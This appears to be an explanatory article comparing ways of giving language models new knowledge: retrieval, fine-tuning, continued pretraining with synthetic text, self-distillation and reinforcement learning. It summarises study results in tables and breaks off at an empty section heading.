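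Test questions that closely resemble the training questions are even less informative. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 on questions about a software library, and the model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly. But the average similarity between a test question and its nearest training question was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means identical. The study therefore added harder tests, such as choosing the right function for a task when the alternatives had similar names.

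A fair test uses questions that do not appear in the training data, even as close paraphrases, and measures each use of a fact separately. The model should also be tested on the same questions before training, to check whether it can already answer them, and again with the source text in the prompt. If it fails even with the text in the prompt, the problem is the question rather than what the model learned. In multiple-choice questions, the wrong options should have appeared as answers in training about as often as the right ones, or the model may choose the more familiar option. Results with and without reasoning should be reported separately, because a model that needs several hundred words of reasoning to find a fact has learned it in a less useful form.

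*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) tests single facts, sets of two to four facts, and inferences such as a person's age on taking a job. It reports that ordinary SFT does worst on the harder kinds. Some decline is inevitable when a question needs several facts, even if the model has no trouble combining them. If a model recalls each fact 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will recall three together only 51% of the time. Tests of whether a model can combine facts should therefore also check whether it recalls each one. The two-hop experiments avoid this problem because the models recalled every individual fact.

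When a new fact replaces an old one, the test should also check for the old answer. Hou and colleagues sample several answers to each question and count a failure if the old fact appears in any of them. A model that reverts to the old answer one time in ten would pass a one-sample test 90% of the time but fail a ten-sample test about 65% of the time.

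## When does retrieval work better than fine-tuning?

Retrieval usually works better than ordinary fine-tuning when a search can find a passage that contains the answer. Its advantage shrinks when the training is more thorough or the search is harder. Fine-tuning can work better for skills and for knowledge that no single passage contains.

### How a retrieval system works

Suppose an orchestra wants a model to answer questions about its archive, which includes the concert programme that gives Oriel Tamsgard's birthplace. Software splits the documents into passages, or chunks, of perhaps a few hundred tokens. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector d, and a database stores the vectors as an index. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When someone asks where Tamsgard was born, the embedding model turns the question into a vector q, and the system scores every passage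 by the dot product q · d. It places the K highest-scoring passages in the prompt with the question, and the language model writes the answer.

Some systems search by words instead. BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives more weight to rare words such as "Tamsgard". Others add a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and reorders the passages by relevance.

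*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) credits a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and others with popularising the method under the name retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG is now the default for companies that want a model to answer questions about their own documents, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

Retrieval puts a fact in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to learn it. One copy of the fact is enough, and no weights change, so the new fact cannot damage old ones. Models also reverse and combine facts much more easily when the text is in the prompt. For the same reason, a model may still be able to use a text in its prompt about a subject that was left out of pretraining.

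### The first comparisons

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, made one of the first direct comparisons of the two methods, using three open-weight models with 7 billion parameters each. They had GPT-4 write 910 multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages on events in the United States from August to November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They fine-tuned the models by continuing pretraining on the passages for at most five epochs, and in a second version they added ten paraphrases of each passage. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, where guessing would score 25%.

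| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.1 | 35.3 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.4 | 21.9 | 51.1 |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases | 58.8 | 39.2 | 56.6 |
| Retrieval | 87.5 | 58.5 | 87.6 |
| Fine-tuning and retrieval | 81.0 | 32.6 | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases and retrieval | 83.0 | 52.0 | 82.6 |

Before fine-tuning, the models did better than guessing partly because they could reason their way to some answers. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose steadily with the number of paraphrases but stayed far below retrieval. Fine-tuning also made retrieval less effective. Llama 2 scored 26 points lower with the passages in its prompt if it had first been fine-tuned on them, so the training must have harmed its ability to use a text as well as its recall.

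This test suited retrieval because each question came from a single passage in the index. A second test used five subjects from the MMLU exam questions, such as anatomy and prehistory, with related Wikipedia articles as the source text. Retrieval raised accuracy by 6 points on average and fine-tuning by 1.5. Retrieval did better in 28 of the 30 combinations of model, subject and prompt type. The reported retrieval scores use the best value of K for each combination, so they somewhat overstate retrieval's accuracy. Mistral's anatomy score without worked examples ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on K, and Ovadia and colleagues found no rule for choosing it.

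Much of the MMLU material was probably in the models' pretraining data. Obscure facts are a harder test of memory, and Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, tested 12 models on three question sets that include many little-known people and things. They used adapters to fine-tune the models on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the opening summaries of the relevant Wikipedia articles. For retrieval, they assumed an ideal search that always returned the right article's summary. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on PopQA, one of the three sets.

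| Model | Neither | Fine-tuning | Retrieval | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 1.6B | 17.0 | 21.8 | 76.1 | 82.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.5 | 30.7 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 32.8 | 81.3 | 81.5 |

Retrieval helped most with the least-known subjects. Using a real search reduced the gain. The best search model ranked the right summary first for only 59% of PopQA questions. Llama 3's accuracy with that model was 61.5%, still nearly twice its score after fine-tuning.

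Soudani and colleagues also found that fine-tuning all the weights can badly damage a model's ability to use information in its prompt. StableLM2 tuned this way answered 25.7% of questions correctly from memory, more than it did with an adapter. But with the right summary in the prompt, it answered only 32.5% correctly, compared with 76.1% before fine-tuning. Tuning with an adapter instead improved its ability to use the summary. Combining an adapter with retrieval helped most of the smaller models and had mixed effects on the larger ones.

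### Was the fine-tuning too weak?

Ovadia and colleagues showed each passage to the model at most five times without paraphrases, and never as questions. Models often need dozens of exposures to learn a fact, and practice with questions helps them use it, so fine-tuning was likely to do poorly. Their finding is only weak evidence about fine-tuning in general, though it is good evidence about training on plain text for a few passes.

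Some later comparisons used even less training. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) supplied passages from 2025 news articles either as text in the prompt or as a small LoRA adapter for each passage. Three models answered 64 to 70% of questions correctly with the text and 9 to 20% with the adapters. But each adapter was trained for one epoch on one rewritten version of its passage and three questions.

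Using both the text and the adapters raised accuracy to between 70 and 77%. Some of this gain may come from practice at answering questions. In a related test, a general question-answering adapter raised one model's score from 28% to 47% when the model read the right passages. With adapters trained on those passages, it scored only 40%.

Training on rewritten versions of a text narrows the gap between fine-tuning and retrieval. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 2 7B the contents of 117 news articles and asked it 468 questions. Continued pretraining on the articles alone helped only modestly. Adding many rewrites in four styles, including questions and answers, brought the model close to a retrieval system that supplied the best-matching article. That system did almost as well as a model given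 the correct article every time, which is unsurprising with only 117 articles to choose from. Without the question-and-answer style, training did about as well as a weaker retrieval system that supplied 512-token chunks. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and one set of rewrites, so some of the training questions may have resembled the test.

In *RING*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compare retrieval with fine-tuning on a much larger corpus. They collected about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025, translated them into English, and wrote 10,000 test questions. They fine-tuned models on the full corpus, then on a large set of questions and answers about it. The table shows accuracy on the English questions and the time each 8-billion-parameter system took to produce its first token.

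| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Time to first token (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.8% | 7.3% | 0.30 s |
| LoRA adapter | 21.4% | 22.7% | 0.34 s |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9% | 28.8% | 0.39 s |
| Retrieval, best document | 33.8% | 31.8% | 1.81 s |
| Retrieval with reranking | 39.5% | 38.3% | 4.05 s |
| RING | 35.1% | 41.2% | 0.40 s |

In Ovadia and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning improved Mistral 6% as much as retrieval did, or 27% as much with paraphrases. Here, full fine-tuning improved the 8-billion-parameter model 74% as much as simple retrieval did, and 62% as much as retrieval with reranking. Stronger training and a harder search probably each explain some of the difference. Even the best retrieval system failed on most of the questions.

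RING stores the documents in an added part of the network and uses reinforcement learning to train the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering. Without the reinforcement learning, the smaller model's accuracy was 28.4% instead of 35.1%, which again suggests that recall is a large part of the problem. RING's designers also chose and ran the methods it was compared with, so its narrow win over retrieval on the larger model needs to be replicated.

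Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* that supervised fine-tuning beats retrieval. They had two language models write more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, each meant to require combining several facts. Mistral 7B answered 27.6% correctly with no new information, 32.0% after continued pretraining, 65.4% with retrieval and 81.3% after supervised fine-tuning. The ranking was the same for two other models.

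The SFT result may depend little on knowledge of the events. Different language models wrote the training and test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so the two sets may overlap closely. The fine-tuned model also had an added output layer trained to choose among the four options. The model could have learned to pick out correct options by cues such as greater length or specificity. The adapters covered only attention layers, which in the experiments by Kaplan and colleagues learned the question format but almost none of the new facts. Testing the model on events missing from its training questions would show how much of the score comes from such cues.

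The questions were also easier for retrieval than their description suggests. Each came from one passage of about 200 tokens, so the system did not have to find facts in separate documents.

In these experiments, retrieval outperforms ordinary fine-tuning, but by much less than the 2023 figures imply. Continued pretraining can outperform retrieval when there is enough synthetic text.

### Where retrieval fails

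Retrieval depends on finding the right passage. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) attributes 74.5% of 200 wrong answers from one system to searches that did not return the supporting document. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) found the same cause for 32.5% of 200 errors by a different system, and for 47% of errors on simple factual questions. A failed search can also mislead the model, which may repeat whatever the wrong passage says.

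A model can still answer wrongly when it has the correct evidence, as happened in 31% of cases in the FAIR-RAG sample. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) traced information through the network and found that when a model answered wrongly, it tended to use the supplied text in a shallow way, and the question had less influence on its answer.

Retrieval is harder when a question needs several passages. A search for "Where was Ilse Varn's teacher born?" may miss the passage that says her teacher, Tamsgard, was born in Aarhus, because that passage does not mention Varn. The system could search again once it has found the teacher's name. Counting how many of the orchestra's soloists were born in Denmark might require hundreds of passages, and retrieving only the top few cannot cover them. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that splitting documents can separate pieces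 of evidence that belong together.

Retrieving more passages helps only up to a point. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that retrieving more passages made the prompt more likely to contain the answer, but answers were best with a moderate number. In the RING experiment, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 33.8% with one document to 37.2% with five, then fell to 36.9% with ten.

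Fine-tuning may work better than retrieval for questions that draw on a whole collection of documents. In a pilot, *CRMA* (2026) fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model on people's personal notes and compared it with a retrieval system that gave three passages to the much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small model did better on questions that required inference across the notes, including all ten in one collection. Ten questions are too few to establish much, and a retrieval system that supplied more than three passages might have done better.

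A system must also decide when to search. If it searches every time, it adds irrelevant text to questions that don't need it. Abonizio and colleagues added retrieved news passages to the prompts of seven unrelated tests, which lowered accuracy more than nearly all of their training methods did. If the model decides for itself, it may answer from outdated memory instead of searching. Self-RAG, described in *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), trains the model on examples that mark when to retrieve.

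Finally, the retrieved text may contradict what the model learned in pretraining. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes 8.1% of the failures it classifies to models that followed their memory instead of the text. But models are sometimes right to ignore the text. Soudani and colleagues found that searches worked worst for the most popular subjects, yet models answered questions about these more accurately than questions about slightly less popular ones, apparently because they relied on what they already knew. Tang and colleagues report that adding adapters trained on the retrieved passages made models follow those passages more often when they conflicted with the models' memory.

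### What each method costs

Sturm, Pichlmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of RAG and Fine-Tuning for Industrial Question-Answering-Applications*, compared costs on BMW's car manuals and its internal reports of vehicle defects. They counted the time of the person using the system as well as the computation. If that person gives up after one wrong answer, the expected cost of a solved question is

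cost = G + V + H × (1 − S)

where G is the cost of running the system once, V the cost of checking its answer, H the cost of finding the answer by hand, and S the share of answers that are correct. Their full formula also allows for repeated attempts. They set V at $0.10 and H at $1. Raising S from 0.4 to 0.8 then saves 40 cents, so retrieval would pay for itself even if the longer prompt added a whole cent to G.

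Retrieval cost the most per request in these experiments but the least per solved question. On the defect reports, one model with no adaptation cost $1.43 per solved question, more than paying a person to do the work, and fine-tuned models cost about as much. But the fine-tuning lasted only one or two epochs, and longer fine-tuning might have lowered their cost.

For a fixed collection, a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later request. Retrieval adds text to each prompt. Ten defect reports, for example, add nearly 4,000 tokens to a question of about 25. Retrieval also takes longer, as the RING timings show. Fine-tuning therefore suits a stable, heavily used collection if the model is accurate enough. If the collection is very small, all of it may fit in the prompt, and the system needs neither training nor search.

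Retrieval works better than fine-tuning when the document collection keeps changing. Replacing a document in an index takes one new embedding and removes the old version immediately. Updating a model's weights takes further training, which can erase what it learned earlier. When Xu and colleagues added news documents in successive rounds, the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from about 27% to 12% after training on 100,000 documents. Mixing in older training data reduced the drop but did not prevent it. RING's accuracy fell much less, but its designers still recommend it mainly for stable collections because it also needs retraining to take in new documents. They also note that RING may distort passages when writing them from memory, which makes its sources harder to check.

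### When fine-tuning is the better choice

Fine-tuning works well for teaching a model a format, style or task, which it can learn in a few epochs from examples that contain no new facts. Retrieval can supply the relevant text, but it does not train the model to handle that text in a particular way.

Fine-tuning can also work better than retrieval when questions depend on broad knowledge of a subject. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested two related 4-billion-parameter models on 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Gemma 3, a general model, answered 46.4% correctly, and MedGemma, a version adapted to medicine, answered 53.3% correctly. Adding retrieval raised Gemma 3's score to 47.3% and lowered MedGemma's to 51.4%, but neither change was statistically significant.

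Such questions usually ask for a diagnosis or the next step in treatment, which a doctor reaches by weighing several findings together. A relevant passage may not be enough to answer them, and a small model may struggle to use three passages while it works through the case. The searchable text was also a poor match because it consisted of explanations written for a different exam. Buskila acknowledges that retrieval might have done better with clinical guidelines or suitable textbooks. MedGemma's developers had also already adapted it to a large body of medical text and images, so this comparison differs from one between retrieval and a quick fine-tuning run on a few thousand facts.

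## What does continued pretraining achieve that ordinary fine-tuning does not?

Continued pretraining can teach a model a fixed set of documents well enough for it to answer new questions about them from memory, but it needs a lot of text. Training on a small collection alone usually teaches the model little. The recent successes come from first using a language model to expand the collection a hundredfold or more.

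### What a larger corpus adds

When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new facts, each fact appeared as a single question and answer, always in the same words. Continued pretraining normally uses far more text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists the corpora behind well-known domain models, which range from 15 billion tokens of medical text to over 500 billion tokens of code. A corpus that large repeats an important fact in many wordings, and similar variety helped models answer questions in the biography experiments.

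Continued pretraining computes the loss on every token, so a sentence such as "Aarhus has produced one famous cellist, Oriel Tamsgard" trains the model to produce the person's name given the city, which a fine-tuning question about Tamsgard's birthplace does not.

Developers also mix in general text like that used in the original pretraining, a practice called replay. Training on this text counteracts weight changes that help with the new domain but make the model worse at ordinary text. In the experiments below, replay makes up between a tenth and a half of the mix.

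Switching to the pretraining objective achieves little if the corpus stays small. Yang and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. Even with replay and a tuned number of epochs, the model answered questions about these texts less accurately than it had before the additional training. They suggest that heavy training on a narrow collection harmed the model's general English, and that the texts expressed each relation in too few ways for the model to learn it.

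### The first domain models

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) made the early case for continued pretraining in *Don't Stop Pretraining*. They took RoBERTa, a model that predicts masked words instead of the next token, and continued pretraining a separate copy on each of four domains, with one pass through 2 to 8 billion tokens per domain. They then fine-tuned each copy on two classification tasks from its domain. The table shows one task per domain, scored by F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100.

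| Domain and task | Original RoBERTa | After text from this domain | After text from an unrelated domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine: how a chemical affects a protein | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Computer science: why one paper cites another | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| News: topic of an article | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Product reviews: whether a review is helpful | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |

The biggest gains came in the two scientific domains, whose vocabulary overlapped least with RoBERTa's original training text. That text already included news, and adding more didn't improve results on this task. Training on an unrelated domain usually made the model worse, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gains. But the 12-point gain in computer science rests on only 139 test examples. Also, none of these tasks requires the model to recall facts, so it could have improved by becoming more familiar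 with scientific prose without learning any new facts.

### A telecommunications model

*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, offers more direct evidence about facts. The team used language models to turn about 93 million tokens of telecommunications text, mostly technical standards for mobile networks, into about 460 million tokens of questions, answers and explanations. After a separate 600-million-parameter model was trained on this material, its accuracy on a telecommunications test rose from 41.6% to 56.7%. When it wrote about the standards, the share of its claims supported by the source rose from 21.5% to 38.8%. Much of the improvement involved precise technical details and acronyms, which the original model had tended to expand wrongly.

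The computation was small. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes two. By that rule, training on the synthetic text once takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. Writing the text with 12-billion-parameter models, the size the team used elsewhere in the project, takes about 1.1 × 10¹⁹. A single Nvidia H100 chip could do both in under two hours at its advertised peak speed, though real runs are several times slower.

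This model had a lot of room to improve because its original training covered only about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. A model already trained on much of the web may gain far less.

### Medical models against their base models

In medicine, the gain from continued pretraining can be small. Several groups have continued pretraining general models on the large, public medical literature and reported better results on medical exams. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared seven such models with the general models they came from. The medical model was significantly better in 12.1% of the comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and statistically tied in 49.8%. Only BioMistral-7B consistently beat its base model, and both of those models did poorly in absolute terms.

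The results differ from earlier reports largely because of the prompts. A model's score depends on details such as how the prompt labels the answer options and which solved examples it includes, and the best prompt for one model is rarely the best for another. A prompt chosen to suit the medical model therefore puts the base model at a disadvantage. Jeong and colleagues tried up to 110 combinations of format and examples for each model on validation questions, then used the best one for the test. They also resampled the test questions 10,000 times to check whether each difference was larger than expected by chance. When they used one fixed prompt for every model and skipped the significance tests, the medical models looked better.

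An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), reports the same conclusion for ten medical language models, including after supervised fine-tuning on medical questions.

The base models' training data probably already included much of the material, because the medical corpora consisted largely of public research articles and clinical guidelines, which are common in web-scale data. If so, the extra training mostly repeated facts from the original training. That would agree with the early RoBERTa results for news, and it would make the medical models poor evidence about teaching a model new facts. Medical adaptation can still help, as MedGemma's seven-point lead over Gemma 3 suggests, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continued pretraining.

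### EntiGraph

Private archives and specialised subjects often have too little text for ordinary continued pretraining. Yang and colleagues tried to overcome this with EntiGraph, which uses one language model to write a large training corpus for another.

EntiGraph first asks a model to list the important entities in a document. For the concert programme, these might be Tamsgard, Aarhus, the cello and the concert hall. It then picks two or three of them and asks the model to explain how they relate in that document. A text about Aarhus and the concert hall has to mention that a cellist from Aarhus is returning to the hall, so it presents Tamsgard's birthplace in a new context. Thirty entities give 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each can produce a different text.

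GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens in this way from the 1.3 million tokens that Llama 3 8B had learned nothing useful from. The source was QuALITY, a reading test with 4,609 multiple-choice questions about its articles and stories. After training on the synthetic text, Llama 3 answered 56.2% of the questions correctly without seeing the documents, up from 39.5%. The original model reached 60.4% with retrieval, so training achieved 80% of retrieval's gain. Combining training with retrieval gave 62.6%. Accuracy rose much more slowly as simple paraphrases were added, and the team stopped at 38 million tokens.

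The synthetic text is meant to contain no facts beyond those in the source, so it may seem odd that it helps. Yang and colleagues explain it with a model of V entities, in which the source states some of the links between them and training only memorises links that appear in the text. EntiGraph repeatedly draws an ordered pair of entities at random. If a chain of stated links connects them, it writes out the links from the first entity to every other entity on the chain. After t draws, the share of all possible links that the trained model knows is roughly

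share known = p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − k / (V(V − 1)))ᵗ]

Here p is the share that the source states directly, and C is the share that can be deduced by following chains. Each deduced link comes up for k of the possible pairs, where k ranges from one to many, and μ(k) is the fraction of deduced links that come up for exactly k pairs.

With 100 entities, there are 9,900 ordered pairs. If 99 of those pairs would produce a particular link, each draw has a 1% chance of producing it, and the chance that it is still missing after 460 draws is about 1%. If only one pair would produce it, the chance that it is still missing after 460 draws is 95%, and lowering that to 1% takes about 45,600 draws. Links that many pairs produce tend to appear early, while rare ones need far more text, which is why accuracy can rise by about the same amount each time the corpus doubles. The formula closely fits the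 measured accuracies. Under the formula, accuracy eventually levels off at p + C, because rewriting can't supply a link that doesn't follow from the source.

### Active Reading

EntiGraph applies the same strategy to every document, whereas in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) the model generates study strategies for each one. These might include drawing up a timeline, writing a quiz or comparing a new concept with a familiar one. The model then applies each strategy separately, and the results become training text.

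The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, with obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and questions about company accounts from FinanceBench. Each method in the table produced about 4 billion words of training text from the same documents. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench, facts stated in the accounts | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
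| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| None, but correct document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

The version aimed at the test told the model what kind of questions to expect, though not the questions themselves.

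Lin and colleagues think Active Reading taught the model more than synthetic questions and answers did because its texts differed more from one another. The advantage doesn't seem to come from containing more of the answers. When they checked 100 of the Wikipedia questions, the synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more of them than Active Reading's texts did.

The Wikipedia result probably overstates how many new facts the model learned. Llama had almost certainly been trained on these articles already, so some of the improvement may be better recall of facts it already stored. The comparison with putting the document in the prompt also depends on which model is used. Given the correct document, Llama 3.1 8B was right 65.9% of the time, and the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version was right 90.6% of the time.

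The method became harder to use as the number of documents grew. The articles behind the Wikipedia questions are about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many other articles to the training set, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by making the training more like pretraining, with larger weight updates and much more general text. As the share of general text grew, accuracy dropped and then recovered, even though the number of training steps on the relevant articles stayed the same. They don't know why. The general text may have restored an ability that the model needed to answer the questions, or it may have made new facts easier to store in the weights.

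They then applied the method to all 6 million articles and released the result as WikiExpert-8B. They trained it for four passes over a trillion synthetic tokens and a trillion of general text, 8 trillion in all, more than half the 15 trillion used to pretrain the original Llama model. This much training requires about 3.8 × 10²³ operations, which would take one H100 over 50,000 hours at peak speed. Accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On two tests of more commonly known facts, accuracy rose by 2 and 4 points.

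### Passing retrieval

By early 2026, most attempts to teach models new documents in this way still did worse than retrieval. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether more synthetic text would close the gap. Using QuALITY again, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens from each of four recipes: paraphrases, EntiGraph, Active Reading, and questions with explained answers. Accuracy levelled off with all four and stayed 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms, or about three percentage points.

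When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both the questions and the documents, training on the questions produced more learning per token. Using a stronger model as the writer barely improved the questions but clearly improved the documents. Han and colleagues therefore mixed questions and Active Reading documents in equal parts. Accuracy kept rising up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%, a relative gain of 2.6% over the 65.3% achieved with retrieval. They then added Focal Rewriting, in which each document concentrates on a particular question, so that the documents cover more topics as well as more styles. This raised accuracy to 68.2%, a relative gain of 4.4% over retrieval.

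They repeated the test with a second model and with two more collections, LongHealth (patient records) and FinanceBench.

| Collection and model | Retrieval | Training | Training and retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY, Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth, Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
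| FinanceBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench, Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

Training beat retrieval in five of the six cases, by 2.6% on average across all six. Using both beat retrieval alone in every case, by 9.1% on average.

Some of this advantage may come from practice at answering questions rather than from knowledge. The trained model had seen many questions with explained answers, while the retrieval system used the model as it was before training. In one of Han and colleagues' experiments, adding questions about patient records to training documents about the QuALITY stories improved accuracy on the stories, which suggests that practice matters, since the records contain nothing about the stories. Questions about the stories helped more, so the model was also learning facts from those questions. A fairer comparison would use a retrieval system whose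 model had practised on questions about other documents.

### What it costs to match retrieval

The QuALITY source in this study consists of 265 documents of about 6,000 tokens each, or 1.6 million in total. Han and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on synthetic versions of these documents and estimated how much text each model would need to match retrieval. The table adds the computation required, using the same rule of thumb as before and assuming that their 70-billion-parameter model generates the text.

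| Model size | Synthetic text, as a multiple of the source | Synthetic tokens | Operations to write the text | Operations to train on it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 102 | 160 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 8 billion | 142 | 230 million | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 4 billion | 177 | 280 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.7 billion | 813 | 1,300 million | 18.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

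In every case, writing the text costs more than training on it. The smallest model is the most expensive to teach because it needs so much more text. At peak speed, an H100 would take about 5 hours for the 14-billion-parameter model and 27 hours for the smallest.

These multiples are extrapolations. Han and colleagues fitted a line to each model's accuracy against the logarithm of the number of tokens, in runs of up to 88 million tokens, and extended it until it reached the accuracy of retrieval. The largest model's line reaches that accuracy at less than twice the tokens of the longest run, but the smallest model's reaches it at 15 times as many, or after nearly four more doublings. If each of those doublings improved accuracy by a fifth less than the line predicts, the smallest model would need about twice as much text as estimated. Llama's accuracy did follow such a line up to 700 million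 tokens, which makes the figures for the larger models more believable.

Han and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive run, 700 million tokens for an 8-billion-parameter model, would take 18.5 hours on one H100. The estimate assumes peak speed and leaves out the compute for reading the source document each time the generating model writes a new text. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the run would occupy one chip for about eight days. But the 1.6 million source tokens amount to perhaps a dozen long books, so doing the same for a large library would take thousands of times more compute.

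### Learning from a copy that can see the document

More text is one way to make training more informative. Another is to get more from each example. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, use two copies of the same model. The teacher has the document in its prompt and the student doesn't. Both read the same question and the same sample answer, and training adjusts the student so that its probabilities for each next token match the teacher's:

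loss = average over answer tokens of KL(teacher with document ‖ student without it)

KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. At Tamsgard's birthplace, the teacher gives "Aarhus" a high probability because it has the programme in its context, and the student has to learn to do the same without it. At words the document doesn't affect, such as "the", the two already agree, so training changes the weights little. Ordinary fine-tuning would push the student towards the exact wording of the sample answer at every token. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation also matches a frozen copy, but that copy has no document and is only used to preserve old knowledge.

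The experiments used four collections of about 200 documents each, drawn from Wikipedia, *The New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. After distillation, Llama 3 8B averaged 88% accuracy without access to the documents. Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions reached 81%, and the original model with retrieval reached 89%. Supervised fine-tuning needed roughly ten times as many training questions to match distillation. Training on the raw text for three passes was much less accurate, reaching at most 63% on any collection.

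The model also forgot less. Its average on six subjects of a general exam fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, compared with 31.9% after supervised fine-tuning. Also training it to keep matching the original model on ordinary instructions brought the average back to 37.2%, with little loss of the new knowledge. The training and test questions came from the same documents, with 30 training questions for every test question, and nothing prevented close matches between them. This affects both training methods equally, so it matters more for the comparison with retrieval than for the one with fine-tuning.

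### Reinforcement learning with the answer supplied

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces. When Hou and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-4B on documents that were new to the model, average accuracy fell to 1.8%. Their method, GRIN, begins with supervised fine-tuning and then adds a correct answer to each group of answers the model generates. Training pulls the model towards the added answer with a strength equal to that answer's reward minus the group's average reward.

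Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model generates eight answers. If all eight are wrong, the average including the supplied answer is 1/9, and the pull toward the supplied answer is 0.89. If six are right, the average is 7/9 and the pull is 0.22. The model therefore starts by imitating the supplied answer and gradually shifts to learning from its own attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the new documents.

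| Method | Single facts | Several facts at once | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier supervised method | 54.5 | 11.4 | 7.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on GRIN's data | 27.6 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| GRIN | 52.5 | 21.2 | 31.7 |
| Retrieval | 69.5 | 11.3 | 39.3 |
| Correct page in the prompt | 76.5 | 34.8 | 36.6 |

GRIN learned no more single facts than the best supervised method, but it was much better at drawing inferences from them. On inferences, it scored almost as well as the untrained model did with the relevant page in its prompt.

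Hou and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning reaches a limit. On a second set of documents, which contradict what the model had already learned, the supervised methods stopped improving after about 15 epochs and were still far behind GRIN at 50. But the extra epochs repeated the same data, so they don't show whether a larger and more varied set would have helped. GRIN also rewards the model for recalling relevant facts before it answers, and other studies have found that this recall helps models combine facts whatever the training method. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRIN's lead over the best supervised method on the second set shrank from 19 points to 3.

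### Limits of the data and limits of fine-tuning

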